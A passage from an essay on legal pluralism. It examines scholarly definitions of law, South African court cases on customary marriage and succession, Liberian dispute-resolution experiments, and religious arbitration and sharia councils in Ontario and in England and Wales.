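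Tamanaha gave a further reason for limiting law to the state. He argued that state law exists because officials identify and enforce it, whereas other norms exist only in the way a group actually lives, so the two are different kinds of thing. Woodman replies that state law also depends on a measure of compliance, and that people outside the state also argue over which answer is correct under their rules. Lawyers write mostly about doctrine and anthropologists mostly about conduct, which makes the contrast look greater than it is. The elders' court supports Woodman, since elders reason about custom as well as follow it.

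Pluralists were already familiar with the idea of a continuum. Merry reports that participants at the 1981 Bellagio conference considered the name "folk law" but worried that it romanticised or belittled such law. They decided that there was no separate type of law for the name to describe, only more and less organised ways of making and applying norms.

Woodman says that researchers can mark out their own topics within this enormous field, and that anthropologists have managed to do so. He is right about the research. Several anthropologists studied disputes instead of "law" because one can recognise a quarrel without a theory of law. But this defends the study of social control more than the use of the word "law". If the rule against wearing a suit in the office is law to a small degree, calling it law adds nothing to calling it a rule. A continuum also doesn't establish how many legal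 orders a place contains, and legal pluralism means having more than one.

Von Benda-Beckmann objects that treating legal pluralism as one continuous variable "is not very helpful", because bodies of law differ in many ways at once. They differ in how specialised they are and whether they are written down. They also differ in what is supposed to make them binding, such as revelation or the will of the people, in how much freedom they leave to those who decide cases, and in which people or territory they are supposed to cover.

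This is also a good criticism of Griffiths's scale. Islamic law has had highly trained scholars and an enormous written literature in places where no official applied it. A gang may have a council and an enforcer but nothing in writing, and its rules may bind only thirty people. Nobody can say which is "more legal" without deciding which of these features matters most. Griffiths chose differentiation, and that choice needs a separate justification.

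Von Benda-Beckmann uses "law" as a tool for comparison, so he keeps the definition minimal and treats everything else as variation to investigate. He leaves out function because law sometimes settles conflicts and sometimes starts them, and effectiveness because people ignore some state law and some religious law. In West Sumatra, *adat*, Islamic law and state law each have rules on whom one may marry and how a marriage ends. Calling all three "law" lets a researcher compare them point by point, whereas reserving the word for the state's rules puts them in different categories from the start.

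He replies to the complaint that "anything" could then be law by saying that admitting non-state law is a separate step from defining what makes rules legal. His own definition requires definite consequences and a group or territory for which people assert the rules.

This excludes fashion and much of morality, which seldom specify consequences. It may not exclude the rules of queuing, because anyone who pushes in must go to the back and the rule covers everyone waiting. Von Benda-Beckmann concedes that his concept may still need refining. He could accept the queue as a minimal case of law. That would not harm a comparison of marriage laws, but it would not settle Merry's question of where law stops.

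### A philosophical concept that does not mention the state

Fabra-Zamora expects analytical jurisprudence to supply a concept of law that is not tied to the state. He points out that Hart's secondary rules need not belong to a state. A non-state body could also make the claims that Raz attributed to legal officials.

If a legal system must both have secondary rules and make the claims to authority that Raz describes, the troublesome organisations no longer count as legal systems. The university does not claim to regulate its students' inheritances, and the diamond dealers' club does not claim to be above the City of New York. A religious order that claims authority over the whole of life, including over kings, still counts. Philosophers can therefore supply a concept of law that is neither statist nor overinclusive in the usual way.

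The same combination has odd results elsewhere. Village elders who accept that the government may overrule them don't claim supremacy, so their custom would not be a legal system, although it is the example that pluralists started from. A gang that runs a district and recognises no higher authority there might qualify. Fabra-Zamora could reply that a good theory can correct common opinion, as biologists did in saying that a whale is not a fish. But biologists could show what their classification explained, and a philosopher who excludes the elders should likewise show what excluding them helps us understand.

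### What could settle the question

Griffiths's argument depends on the scale having no natural break, and he says that a yes-or-no concept is useful where nature is discontinuous. Sociologists could test for a break by comparing many groups to see whether anything changes abruptly when a third party gains the power to decide disputes. For example, strangers might become willing to trade on credit, or rules might begin to outlast the people who made them. A sudden change at that point would give Galanter's threshold or Santos's requirement of a third party a factual basis, while a gradual one would support Griffiths.

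The case studies pluralists usually rely on cannot answer this question. Schwartz compared two settlements, and Moore, Ellickson and Bernstein each described one or two communities chosen for other reasons. A larger comparison would need a way to measure differentiation, but Griffiths's scale has no units and ranks cases by judgement.

Such a finding would not oblige other people to use the word "law" in the same way. A judge has to apply her own system's rules about what counts as law, whatever sociologists discover about strangers and credit. Someone who wants to know what Yapese villagers mean by law has to ask them. The disagreement lasts partly because each side wants one definition to serve all these purposes. Von Benda-Beckmann rightly advises judging a definition by how well it serves its particular purpose.

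Griffiths's advice to replace "law" with "normative order" makes sense in sociology. A theory of why people follow rules works equally well with either term, and "normative order" avoids a good deal of confusion. The advice is harder to follow outside sociology. The label "customary law" gave people in the Dutch East Indies some protection against colonial officials, and villagers who want a land registry to respect their elders' veto have a similar reason to keep calling that veto law.

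## Whether the line between weak and strong pluralism holds

Suppose the land registry in the invented village starts refusing any deed that the elders have not approved. The elders go on hearing the same families and giving the same reasons. Before the change, Griffiths would have called the village a case of strong pluralism. Now that the registry enforces the elders' veto, perhaps the state has absorbed it and only weak pluralism remains. Or perhaps there are now two rules, a state law about deeds and a village custom that would continue if the registry stopped enforcing it.

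### Shahar on the state as a single body

Shahar thinks Griffiths went wrong by asking what law is without asking what a state is. He argues that Griffiths's article assumes, without saying so, that the state is clearly separate from society and that it is one consistent body. On these assumptions, a religious or indigenous law that gains state recognition becomes part of state law and loses any effect of its own. Shahar finds it ironic that Griffiths shares this picture of state law with legal centralists.

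He finds the same view of the state in Tamanaha's 1993 article, although Griffiths and Tamanaha disagreed about nearly everything else. This view led Griffiths to exaggerate how independent other legal orders are, and Tamanaha to exaggerate the state's role in creating law.

Shahar takes his alternative from the political scientist Timothy Mitchell, who argued that people draw the boundary between state and society themselves and often gain power by doing so. On this view, a state is a collection of courts, ministries and agencies that may work against one another.

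One of Shahar's examples is the *sulha*, a customary agreement by which Arabs in Israel settle a dispute peacefully. Nurit Tsafrir found that a *sulha* often influences criminal cases in the state's courts. It can improve a defendant's chance of avoiding prison, but judges have occasionally taken it as a sign of guilt. Shahar infers that lawyers will argue for or against recognising a *sulha* depending on which helps their side. If he is right, whether this custom counts in state law can change from one hearing to the next.

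His other example is Israel's religious courts. Until 2001 a Muslim woman who wanted maintenance from her husband had to sue in a sharia court, whereas Jewish, Christian and Druze women could choose between a religious court and a civil one. Women's and civil rights groups campaigned for more than six years to give Muslims the same choice. In November 2001 parliament opened the civil family courts to them in most family matters, though not in marriage and divorce themselves. The choice of court affects both the procedure and the law the judge applies, so it can change what a woman receives.

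Griffiths would have called all of this weak pluralism, because it was an arrangement within state law. Shahar proposes to redefine the terms from the litigant's point of view, so that pluralism is strong if a person can take the same matter to more than one tribunal and weak if the legal system assigns each group to its own tribunal. By this test, the 2001 act made pluralism in Israel stronger, even though it extended the jurisdiction of the state's civil courts.

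The example shows that arrangements within state law can matter a great deal to the people under them. But Shahar's test measures how much choice a litigant has, not how independent a legal order is. In the early colonial period, an Aboriginal community whose members never went near a British court had its own law but no choice of tribunal, so its situation was not strong pluralism in Shahar's sense. It was not weak pluralism either, because he allows that only within a single legal system. He concedes that it might be clearer to drop the words "strong" and "weak".

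Shahar may also be too hard on Griffiths, whose semi-autonomous social fields are by definition open to outside rules. Woodman reads Griffiths as holding that a state turns another legal order into state law only if it both formally adopts that order and destroys the autonomy of the social field in which the order operates. On this reading, the village still has strong pluralism as long as the elders can enforce their veto without the registry. This is a better test than recognition alone because an observer can check it.

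### Woodman's compromise

Woodman objected that state law is a social fact as well as a set of doctrines. If state law and custom both exist in what people do, a researcher can compare the custom that courts apply with the custom that people follow. Woodman had made this comparison in Ghana and Nigeria, where he distinguished "lawyers' customary law" from folk law.

He therefore proposed, as a compromise, that scholars keep the name "legal pluralism" for both kinds but remember that findings about one may not apply to the other. He thought it natural to call a state's marriage law plural if one set of its rules comes from Islamic law, several from local customs and another from English law. He added that a non-state legal order can also be internally plural, although hardly anyone had studied this. A church with separate rules for clergy and laity would be an example.

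A drawback of this compromise is that it makes every legal order plural to some degree. Woodman found no principled way to separate pluralism within a legal order from what Griffiths had called diversity, so he chose to count all of it as pluralism.

Later in the same article, Woodman questioned whether state law has clear boundaries at all. Judges draw on the community's standards when they decide what the law is, so rules that no legislature enacted become part of it. Statutes and precedents are separate sources, and it is not always certain which prevails. Moore's social fields also lack clear boundaries, since the people who make a rule may not be the people who obey it, and one rule may apply to more people than another. Woodman concluded that legal pluralism is a matter of degree and that no situation is completely unitary.

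His first position is more useful. A custom that depends on a court still differs from one that would survive without a court, even if the line between them is blurred, and a researcher who stops distinguishing them can no longer ask how one turns into the other.

### Pluralism as a perspective

Pirie has complained that the concept of legal pluralism is "too general to be particularly useful", because if pluralism is everywhere, finding it in a particular place reveals little. Shahar and Yefet (2023), in *Rethinking the Rethinking of Legal Pluralism*, reply that critics expect too much of the concept. They found that mentions of "legal pluralism" in Google Scholar rose from 27 in 1975 to 4,520 in 2022, and they think a term used in so many disciplines was bound to become confused. They see legal pluralism as a research perspective that directs attention to the possibility that several bodies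 of law govern the same activities, but does not predict or explain what people will do.

The perspective has four premises: several legal orders exist in every society, they influence each other so deeply that they partly create each other, power shapes their relations, and so do the choices of the people who use them. Shahar and Yefet illustrate the last premise with Keebet von Benda-Beckmann's research in a Minangkabau village in West Sumatra. Disputants there looked for the institution most likely to favour them, and the people who ran the institutions looked for disputes that would serve their own interests.

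Shahar and Yefet advise researchers to choose whatever definition of law suits the study, preferably a broad one that covers both non-state law and pluralism within a single system. This is sensible for someone planning fieldwork. But their second premise, that legal orders change each other profoundly, is an empirical claim that could be false in a given place. On Kilimanjaro, for example, the 1963 land act changed little for most families. How far recognition changes a custom therefore has to remain an open question, and South Africa is a good place to examine it.

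### Official and living customary law in South Africa

South Africa's constitution requires courts to apply customary law where it is applicable, subject to the constitution and to legislation on customary law. Courts can also "develop" customary law, which means changing a rule to bring it into line with the Bill of Rights.

Official customary law is custom as state courts and statutes record it, while living customary law is custom as the community now practises it. They come to differ because they change in different ways. A judge may accept a textbook's account of a custom, and later judges may follow that decision for decades. Meanwhile, families adapt the custom whenever their circumstances change, and nobody writes the changes down. "Living customary law" resembles Ehrlich's "living law", but covers only the present practice of communities that have a customary law.

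### *Bhe* and the oldest male heir

In *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others* (2004), the Constitutional Court of South Africa considered a rule of male primogeniture, under which a man's property passes to his closest senior male relative. Nontupheko Bhe had two young daughters with a man who died without a will in 2002. They had lived in a shack on a plot he owned in Khayelitsha, near Cape Town. The local magistrate treated the dead man's father as the only heir, and the father planned to sell the property to pay for the funeral.

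The magistrate was applying section 23 of the Black Administration Act of 1927 and its regulations, which sent the estates of many black South Africans through a separate procedure based on custom. *Custom versus customary law* records that the primogeniture rule had survived an earlier challenge in 2000, when the Supreme Court of Appeal found that it did not offend public policy. In *Bhe*, the courts tested the rule against the constitution.

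Deputy Chief Justice Langa, writing for the majority, recognised that official customary law, which came from statutes, textbooks and court decisions, could differ from living custom, and that magistrates continued to apply the official version even where people had adapted their practice. ESCR-Net's *Bhe v. Magistrate Khayelitsha & Ors* reports the court's view that section 23 had "ossified" official customary law. But the judges had little evidence of what the living rule was, and Langa doubted that courts could develop it quickly enough one case at a time. The majority struck down section 23 and the primogeniture rule for violating the rights of women and of children born outside marriage. They put the affected estates under the Intestate Succession Act, the ordinary statute for people who die without a will, with special provision for men who had more than one wife.

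Justice Ngcobo dissented in part. He would have kept the customary rule and changed it so that an eldest daughter could also inherit.

Scholars criticise the majority on different grounds. Van Niekerk argues that abolishing a rule so central to indigenous law would be a "theoretical exercise" and would widen the gap between living and official law. Maunatlala (2023) objects that the court brought custom into line with the constitution by extending common-law solutions to it, an approach that a later reform statute continued. *Customary succession and the development of customary law* argues that the rule was already a distortion of a looser living principle, under which the oldest man in the family took the dead man's place and managed the property for the family's benefit, whereas state courts had treated him as its owner.

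These criticisms have different implications for legal pluralism. If the state's courts had distorted the rule, the Constitutional Court mostly abolished something that earlier courts had made, and the case belongs to weak pluralism. If van Niekerk is right that families will continue to follow the old rule, there is strong pluralism too, because the custom is effective without any court. The judgment cannot show which families follow it. Langa did allow them to divide an estate differently if everyone with an interest in it agreed and the result was consistent with the act.

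### *Mayelane* and the first wife's consent

In *Mayelane v Ngwenyama* (2013), the same court investigated the custom much more thoroughly. Modjadji Mayelane had married Hlengani Moyana under Tsonga custom in 1984. After he died in 2009, Mphephu Ngwenyama said he had also married her, in 2008. Mayelane replied that nobody had told her about a second marriage and that it was invalid without her consent.

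The Recognition of Customary Marriages Act of 1998 allows a man to have more than one customary wife and does not mention the first wife's consent. However, it requires the parties to marry in accordance with customary law. The judges therefore had to look outside the Act to determine whether her consent was required.

After the hearing, the judges asked for more evidence and received affidavits from people in polygynous marriages, traditional leaders and academic experts. The witnesses disagreed about consent, but the majority of the judges thought their accounts were more consistent than they first seemed. A husband had to tell his first wife that he intended to marry again, and people expected her to agree and help with the arrangements. If she refused, the husband and then both families tried to persuade her, and the dispute could end in divorce. If he never told her, the community would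 not recognise the second marriage.

That was enough to decide the case, because Moyana had not told Mayelane. The majority nevertheless developed Tsonga customary law for the future. They held that equality and dignity require the first wife's consent, so a later marriage without it is invalid. Justices Zondo and Jafta wrote separately that the evidence had already proved a rule requiring consent, so the law did not need developing.

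*Mayelane* falls on both sides of the line. The consent rule is state law, because the court made it and can enforce it. But families also decide whether a second marriage goes ahead through the conversations and meetings that the witnesses described, without waiting for a judge. If a husband tells his first wife and she refuses, but both families eventually support the second marriage anyway, the neighbours may treat the new wife as married while a court treats her as single. Recognition would then have produced an official version of the custom without replacing the one people live by.

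The court's method was much better than relying on textbooks, but the court still had to turn a process of persuasion into a rule that a marriage either satisfies or fails. Affidavits for a lawsuit are also an imperfect record of practice, since the people who sign them know what is at stake. The judges disagreed over whether consent was already required, which shows how uncertain such evidence can be.

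### A customary marriage followed by a civil one

The state played a far larger part in *VVC v JRM and Others* (2026), a case in the Constitutional Court of South Africa. A couple married under customary law in August 2011 without a property contract. By statute, their marriage was therefore "in community of property", meaning that each owned half of everything. In 2019 they signed an antenuptial contract, a property agreement made before marriage, which provided that their planned civil marriage would be out of community of property. They married in a civil ceremony in 2021 and later sought a divorce. The wife argued that the change had deprived her of a share in assets registered in her husband's name.

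In 2024 the High Court declared the contract invalid. It also held that the section of the 1998 act that seemed to allow such contracts was unconstitutional, because spouses could change their property arrangements without a court's supervision. On 21 January 2026 a majority of the Constitutional Court, in a judgment by Justice Majiedt, refused to confirm that the section was unconstitutional. Justice Rogers dissented. The majority described the relationship as "a single, continuous marriage" that began as a customary one.

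Press reports conflict on what this meant for the contract. The Citizen headlined its report *ConCourt rules post-customary marriage antenuptial contracts are valid*, while TimesLIVE's *What’s your take on the ConCourt’s ruling on customary and civil marriages?* (2026) reports that contracts signed after a customary marriage are invalid. TimesLIVE's account fits the majority's reasoning better, because if the marriage began in 2011, a contract signed in 2019 came too late to be antenuptial.

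This is close to a pure case of weak pluralism. Custom determined how the couple became married in 2011, but the reported arguments over property were all about a statute, a contract and the constitution. Joint ownership in equal halves also came from the statute. Recognition had given the customary marriage legal consequences that did not depend on customary rules about a wife's property.

The three cases suggest that recognition always creates a rule of state law, and that the community's own rule can continue alongside it. That depends on whether people still follow the community's rule and can still change it. Judges can settle what state law is in a judgment, but finding out whether the community's rule continues takes observation like Moore's on Kilimanjaro.

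### Chanock and the making of custom

So far the argument has assumed that a custom existed before the state recognised it. The historian Martin Chanock questioned this in *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), finding that much of what officials in colonial Malawi and Zambia called customary law was new. As Shahar and Yefet summarise his argument, the colonial state turned local norms into law while the economy and society were changing rapidly. The version of custom that became dominant suited white administrators and the older African men who assisted them.

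Colonial courts then gave that version a force it had lacked. An elder's opinion about marriage might once have been one of several views that a family argued over. When a court adopted it, it became a rule, and anyone who disagreed had to argue against the court as well as the elder. Von Benda-Beckmann and Turner report that chiefs with colonial authority used customary law to strengthen their control over land at the expense of women's rights.

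Chanock's finding is a serious problem for anyone who treats customary law as a clear example of strong pluralism. Chiefs and courts may have shaped the custom a researcher records, so a legal order that seems independent of the state may be partly the state's product. Griffiths can still say that a legal order needs to be effective in its own field, not ancient or untouched. But he has to show that people would follow the custom without official support, since a chief's account of it may depend on the chief's official position.

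It is just as much a problem for the view that a state simply takes over custom by recognising it. If recognition produces a new version, the older practice has not moved into state law, and some of it may continue elsewhere. Von Benda-Beckmann and Turner similarly argue that critics of customary law concentrated on state institutions and political rhetoric and overlooked other settings where people used different versions.

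A colonial origin also does not settle whether a rule is living custom today. A rule that a court and a few chiefs made up in the 1930s may have remained in use only in court, or families may have adopted it and taught it to their children. If they now follow it without any court's help, it has become their custom, and a judge who dismissed it as a colonial invention would replace their practice with an older one that they no longer use.

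## Whether non-state law deserves deference

Suppose everyone agrees that the elders' veto in the invented village is law, and families obey it without help from any court. The neighbour ignores the elders, buys the field and registers his deed. Knowing that the veto is law does not settle whether a judge should cancel the deed or whether the neighbour did anything wrong.

### The step from legality to obligation

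A defender of the elders might argue that the veto is law in this village, that people ought to respect the law of the place where they do business, and that the neighbour therefore ought to have asked. The conclusion depends on the second claim, which is a moral claim that no definition of law can establish.

Legal philosophers have made the same point about the state's law. Hart wanted people to be able to say that a statute is law but too wicked to obey. Raz argued in *The Authority of Law* that there is no general obligation to obey the law, even in a reasonably just country. People have good reasons not to kill and to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else, but those reasons come from the harm they would otherwise do and the need to coordinate. If legal status alone does not morally bind people to obey an act of parliament, it does not bind them to obey village custom either.

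A rule can also bind people without being law. The credit association's code is not law by Tamanaha's test, but the neighbour agreed to it when he joined, and he would wrong the other members if he took their money and then broke the code.

The word "law" sounds like a reason to obey, so it is easy to overlook that a rule can be law without people being obliged to obey it. Anne Griffiths observes that people have used legal pluralism to uphold authority and to favour one set of legal claims over another. She asks who has the power to make law, and for whose benefit.

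At least four things could fill the gap: consent, effectiveness, a group's right to govern itself, and the protection of people's expectations.

The argument from consent works well for the credit association and for merchants who sign an arbitration clause, but badly for rules that people are born under. The farmer's sister never chose her village or her religion, and she might lose her family if she left either. David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government merely by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

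Officials have reason to be cautious about overriding an effective non-state rule, because the rule keeps order and overriding it may start a feud or leave people with no rule at all. But effectiveness alone does not justify deference, since a gang's protection racket can also be effective and nobody thinks a court should enforce its demands.

The usual argument for deferring to indigenous peoples' law is that they have a right to govern themselves, because they had their own law before the present state existed and mostly never agreed to give it up. This argument does not apply to a club of diamond dealers, which has no such history. However, the right belongs to the group, so someone has to speak for the group, and in a village that is usually the elders.

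Expectations matter because people marry, buy land and plan for old age on the assumption that the usual rules will continue. This argument applies to unfair rules as much as to fair ones. It supports changing the rules slowly and with warning more strongly than it supports leaving them unchanged.

In the land sale, these reasons support different outcomes. The neighbour consented to the association's code, but the sister consented to nothing. The elders can appeal to self-government and to what village families have long expected, but the neighbour also has expectations, because he relied on the land register. Much of this depends on who uses non-state forums, whether they have any choice, and how they fare there, but none of it depends on which of the rules are law.

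### The figure of 90%

Writers on development often repeat that customary systems cover up to 90% of the population in parts of Africa. *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law’s Foundations* quotes the figure from a 2005 World Bank paper, *Customary Law and Policy Reform*, by Leila Chirayath, Caroline Sage and Michael Woolcock.

The original wording is more cautious than most repetitions of it. "Up to" makes 90% the top of a range, and "parts of Africa" doesn't name the places. "Covering" is the least clear word. The quoted passage gives a population figure for only one country, Sierra Leone, where about 85% of people fall under the jurisdiction of customary law as the constitution defines it. That figure includes everyone to whom custom applies, even people who have never had a dispute and people who took theirs to a magistrate. The same people are also subject to state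 law. Readers can also easily confuse the 90% figure with the same paper's figure for land transactions in countries like Mozambique and Ghana.

The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that in some countries custom applies to most people. It does not show that 90% of disputes go to chiefs, let alone that 90% of Africans prefer them. Someone who takes a dispute to the elders because the nearest court is a day's journey away may not prefer the elders to a court.

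Surveys of actual disputes are more informative. *Preserving Peace in Rural Liberia through Alternative Dispute Resolution*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that almost three quarters of the people with land disputes in one Liberian study had sought help from an informal authority. But "informal authority" included relatives and neighbours as well as local leaders, and asking a relative to talk to a neighbour is hardly an appeal to customary law.

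### Who goes to court in Liberia

Some of the best evidence on how people choose between custom and the state comes from Liberia. Civil wars between 1989 and 2003 killed hundreds of thousands of people and displaced most of the population. Courts and police remained inefficient and often corrupt, so rural people relied mainly on local leaders, relatives and neighbours.

In *Citizen or subject?*, Sandefur and Siddiqi (2012) built a simple model of how plaintiffs choose a forum and tested it on survey data covering more than 4,500 disputes taken to customary or formal institutions. The model predicts that plaintiffs are more likely to turn to the state when custom puts them at a disadvantage against a particular opponent. The survey data fit this prediction. For example, members of an ethnic minority who had a complaint against someone from the majority were more likely to choose formal law.

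The survey also showed that plaintiffs were more satisfied with customary remedies than with formal verdicts, and that defendants were less dissatisfied. The two economists call custom "Pareto superior" in this sense, meaning that one side does better and the other does no worse.

This supports custom, but less than it seems to, because people chose their forum. Those who went to the elders were disproportionately people the elders would treat well. A minority plaintiff who avoided the elders might have been very unhappy with their decision. Defendants' feelings are also hard to interpret. If a formal court rules for a weak plaintiff against a powerful man, he will be dissatisfied, but that doesn't count against the court.

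*Delivering Justice to the Poor* reports a later randomised trial of legal aid by Sandefur and Siddiqi. Community paralegals with some training in state law offered free help to villagers who had disputes, mediating between the parties and speaking up for their clients before chiefs and officials. Because this help was assigned at random, the comparison avoids the survey's selection problem. Clients did better in their disputes, and their households, especially the children, had a more secure supply of food. The economists concluded that the poor gain most from bringing state law into village mediation, rather than from drawing villagers into the magistrates' courts.

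In another Liberian experiment, Robert Blair, Sabrina Karim and Benjamin Morse evaluated a Liberian National Police programme in rural communities over 14 months. In a summary in the Watson Institute's *Establishing the Rule of Law in Weak and War-torn States* (2019), they report that people learned more about the law, property rights became more secure, and simple assault and domestic violence fell. Trust in the police, the courts and the government did not improve. Residents also reported more crimes, and almost all of the increase came from people disadvantaged by customary ways of settling disputes.

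The police experiment and the survey support each other. When the state becomes easier to reach, the people who turn to it are mostly those who fare badly under custom, and they do so without coming to trust the state. Widespread use of customary forums is therefore poor evidence of consent, because at least some users would have gone elsewhere if they could.

Turning to the state has risks too. In *Legal Empowerment and Horizontal Inequalities after Conflict*, Waldorf examines two legal aid programmes in Liberia. He thinks such work has modest potential to reduce inequalities between groups, but warns that it can also strengthen group identities, weaken social cohesion and, at worst, set off violence.

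### Training villagers to settle disputes

Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2014), in *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?*, studied an attempt to improve village justice from within. This was a "peace education" campaign that the United Nations refugee agency ran with a Liberian organisation, the Justice and Peace Commission. Pairs of facilitators held eight day-long workshops over two months for groups of about 35 men and women. They used lectures, discussion and role play to teach people how to negotiate their own disputes and mediate those of others, with quarrels over land as a common example.

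The study covered 246 towns and villages in three counties. The workshops were assigned at random, but funding cuts limited them to 86 of these communities, and the other 160 served for comparison. In most of the 86, the workshops reached about 15% of adults. The researchers surveyed nearly 5,500 people about a year later and returned after three years.

After one year, about 5% of people in the communities with workshops had an unresolved land dispute, compared with 7% in the comparison communities. About 14% of land disputes in the workshop communities ended in the destruction of property, compared with 19% in the comparison communities. People who had not attended the workshops also benefited.

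By the third year there was no longer any difference in how many disputes people resolved. The researchers think the workshops may have helped communities clear a backlog of old quarrels, leaving fewer to resolve. The effect on violence lasted. Land disputes were 19 percentage points less likely to involve threats, destruction or physical violence, a fall of 41%.

Some of the effects were harmful. After one year, 3.8% of the communities with workshops reported a witch hunt, compared with 1.5% of the others. Witch hunts were a traditional but illegal way to find and punish supposed wrongdoers. This increase did not last. Violent strikes and protests also rose by 1.6 percentage points, from almost none. A possible explanation is that people who get better at acting together outside the courts also get better at punishing together, but the trial did not test this.

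The gains were uneven. Hartman, Blair and Blattman (2018), in *Engineering Informal Institutions*, found that after three years people with political connections felt more secure in their property, while those with fewer connections felt less secure. J-PAL adds that poorer villagers and villagers who did not own their land were among those who felt slightly less secure. A poor tenant who settles peacefully with a chief's cousin may have given up a claim he would once have fought for.

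The experiment did not compare village justice with courts, so it cannot show that a judge should defer to the elders. It does show that communities can become much less violent without becoming fairer to their weaker members, which is a problem for the view that effectiveness alone justifies deference. It also shows that outsiders can change informal practice without abolishing it. The campaign cost about $1.2 million, or $946 for each act of violence that J-PAL estimates it prevented.

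### Ontario and religious arbitration

The debate over deference has been most heated where religious bodies handle family disputes in liberal democracies. Ontario's Arbitration Act of 1991 let people choose an arbitrator and the law the arbitrator would apply. Some Jewish and Muslim couples used it to settle property matters in a divorce under religious law, and courts could enforce the results. The practice drew little attention until late 2003, when Syed Mumtaz Ali, a retired lawyer, announced an Islamic Institute of Civil Justice that would arbitrate under sharia. He suggested that observant Muslims had a religious duty to use such a tribunal.

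That suggestion alarmed many people, including the Canadian Council of Muslim Women. A woman who believes that refusing arbitration makes her a bad Muslim can sign an agreement that the law considers voluntary and still feel that she has no choice. The provincial government asked Marion Boyd, a former attorney general, to investigate. Her report, *Dispute Resolution in Family Law* (2004), found no evidence that arbitration systematically discriminated against women in family cases. It recommended that religious arbitration continue with safeguards, including independent legal advice, screening for domestic violence and written records.

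Boyd's finding reassured few of her critics, partly because arbitrators had not been required to keep records that would reveal discrimination. After protests in several cities, Premier Dalton McGuinty announced in September 2005 that Ontario would have no religious arbitration of family disputes and "one law for all Ontarians". A 2006 act put this into effect by requiring family arbitrators to apply the law of Ontario or of another Canadian jurisdiction. A decision under any other law has no legal force.

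The act did not close any tribunal. A rabbi can still oversee a religious divorce in Toronto, and a couple can still divide their furniture as an imam advises. But if one spouse later changes her mind, the other cannot ask a court to enforce the division. The reform therefore ended a form of weak legal pluralism and left the strong form alone. It also ended court enforcement for Jewish couples, though the proposal for a Muslim tribunal had caused the controversy.

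### Sharia councils in England and Wales

In England and Wales the debate concerned bodies that had no legal powers. In 2016 the government appointed a panel led by Mona Siddiqui, a professor of Islamic studies, to find out whether sharia councils were applying religious law in ways incompatible with domestic law. Its report, the Home Office's *independent review into the application of sharia law in England and Wales* (2018), describes a sharia council as a voluntary local association of scholars who advise Muslims, mainly on religious marriage and divorce. Estimates of the number of councils ranged from 30 to 85, and the panel found only ten with a website.

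More than 90% of the people who used the councils were women who wanted an Islamic divorce. They came from every social class and level of education. The reason so few were men lies in the three ways to end an Islamic marriage:

- *Talaq* is a declaration by the husband alone. He does not need a council.
- *Khula* is a divorce that the wife requests and the husband agrees to, perhaps after some persuasion.
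- *Faskh* is a dissolution that a Muslim jurist grants to the wife when the husband will not agree.

Women gave several reasons for wanting a religious divorce. Some believed they were still married in the eyes of God until they had one, even after a civil divorce. Others faced pressure from relatives who would not accept that the marriage was over, or worried that a Muslim country would not recognise an English decree. Cost also mattered, as most councils charged between £300 and £500, and cuts to legal aid had made a civil divorce harder to afford.

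Many could not seek a civil divorce because they had married in an Islamic ceremony and never registered the marriage. Some couples did not know they had to register it, and others meant to but never did. Some used the religious ceremony to satisfy their families while they lived together. In other cases, one partner wanted to avoid the financial consequences of a legal marriage.

*Khula* puts the wife in a weak bargaining position because it requires her husband's agreement, and he can demand something in return. The panel heard of councils that invited women to make concessions to their husbands in return for a divorce, and it noted that men never had to. Often the wife returned the *mahr*, the gift that a husband gives or promises when they marry, along with other presents. Some husbands demanded much more. A council can also end the marriage without the husband's agreement, through *faskh*,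 which should limit what he can demand. Councils granted a divorce in practically every case, but they could take a long time, which made *faskh* less of a constraint on him.

A civil divorce strengthens the wife's position before a religious council. Most councils treated a final civil decree as enough and issued the religious divorce as a formality, though some went over all the evidence again. The Islamic Council of Europe's 2017 fatwa against accepting such divorces was therefore not typical of the councils the panel heard about. The wife's position in a religious forum depended partly on whether she was also married under civil law, much as contractors in the New York dress trade bargained with rights they never took to court.

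Practice varied widely, sometimes within a single council. Some councils reported violence to the police, waived fees for poor women and sent questions about children to the civil courts. One asked the victim of a forced marriage to attend at the same time as her family. Others asked intrusive questions about the marriage or insisted on "mediation", which usually meant an attempt at reconciliation. Only one of the mediators the panel came across had recognised training.

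The review's evidence was limited. Several women's rights organisations boycotted it because they objected to its terms and to some panel members. The panel found it hard to persuade women with bad experiences to testify, and it did not watch any council decide a case. It had little direct evidence of bad practice, and based its confidence on second-hand accounts and on admissions from every council it visited that bad practice existed. Sandberg (2018), in *A Fear of Sharia*, called the report a wasted opportunity, though he thought research over the previous decade had taught outsiders a good deal about how some councils work. He added that much of this knowledge is about how councils present themselves to researchers.

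The panel proposed two main changes to the law. It wanted to penalise anyone who conducts an Islamic wedding if the couple did not also marry in civil law, so that wives would have a right to a civil divorce and a share of the property. It also wanted to extend to Muslims a provision that already helped Jewish wives, under which a judge may refuse to finalise a civil divorce until the couple have divorced religiously. The threat of refusal puts pressure on a husband who wants to be free to remarry in civil law, but it does little for a wife whose husband is content to wait.

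Most of the panel also wanted the state to create a body to write a code of practice for the councils and check whether they followed it. Under the code, councils would deal only with religious marriage and divorce, refer disputes about money and children to the courts, and issue a religious divorce whenever there was a civil one. None of the councils opposed some form of regulation. They told the panel that they could not organise it themselves, because each mosque is independent and a board they had set up in 2009 had hardly ever met. One member of the panel dissented, believing that a state-backed scheme would give the councils a quasi-legal status and suggest that Muslims needed a separate forum for their family disputes.

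In a written statement, *Thursday 1st February 2018*, Home Secretary Amber Rudd told Parliament that the government had published the review. The government refused to set up the regulatory body, for much the same reason the dissenting member gave. It has not made civil registration of Islamic marriages compulsory either.

Court rulings have since clarified and weakened the legal position of unregistered wives. In 2018 a High Court judge held that one couple's Islamic ceremony, twenty years earlier, had produced a void marriage, a defective marriage that still lets a court divide the property. The Court of Appeal disagreed in its 2020 "non-marriage" ruling, so a wife in that position cannot claim the financial orders that follow a divorce or an annulment. In 2022 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed regulating the person who conducts a wedding instead of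 the building where it takes place, which would make it easier for a religious ceremony to count as a legal one. In October 2025 the government said it would reform wedding law and consult on the details.

### Okin on power inside groups

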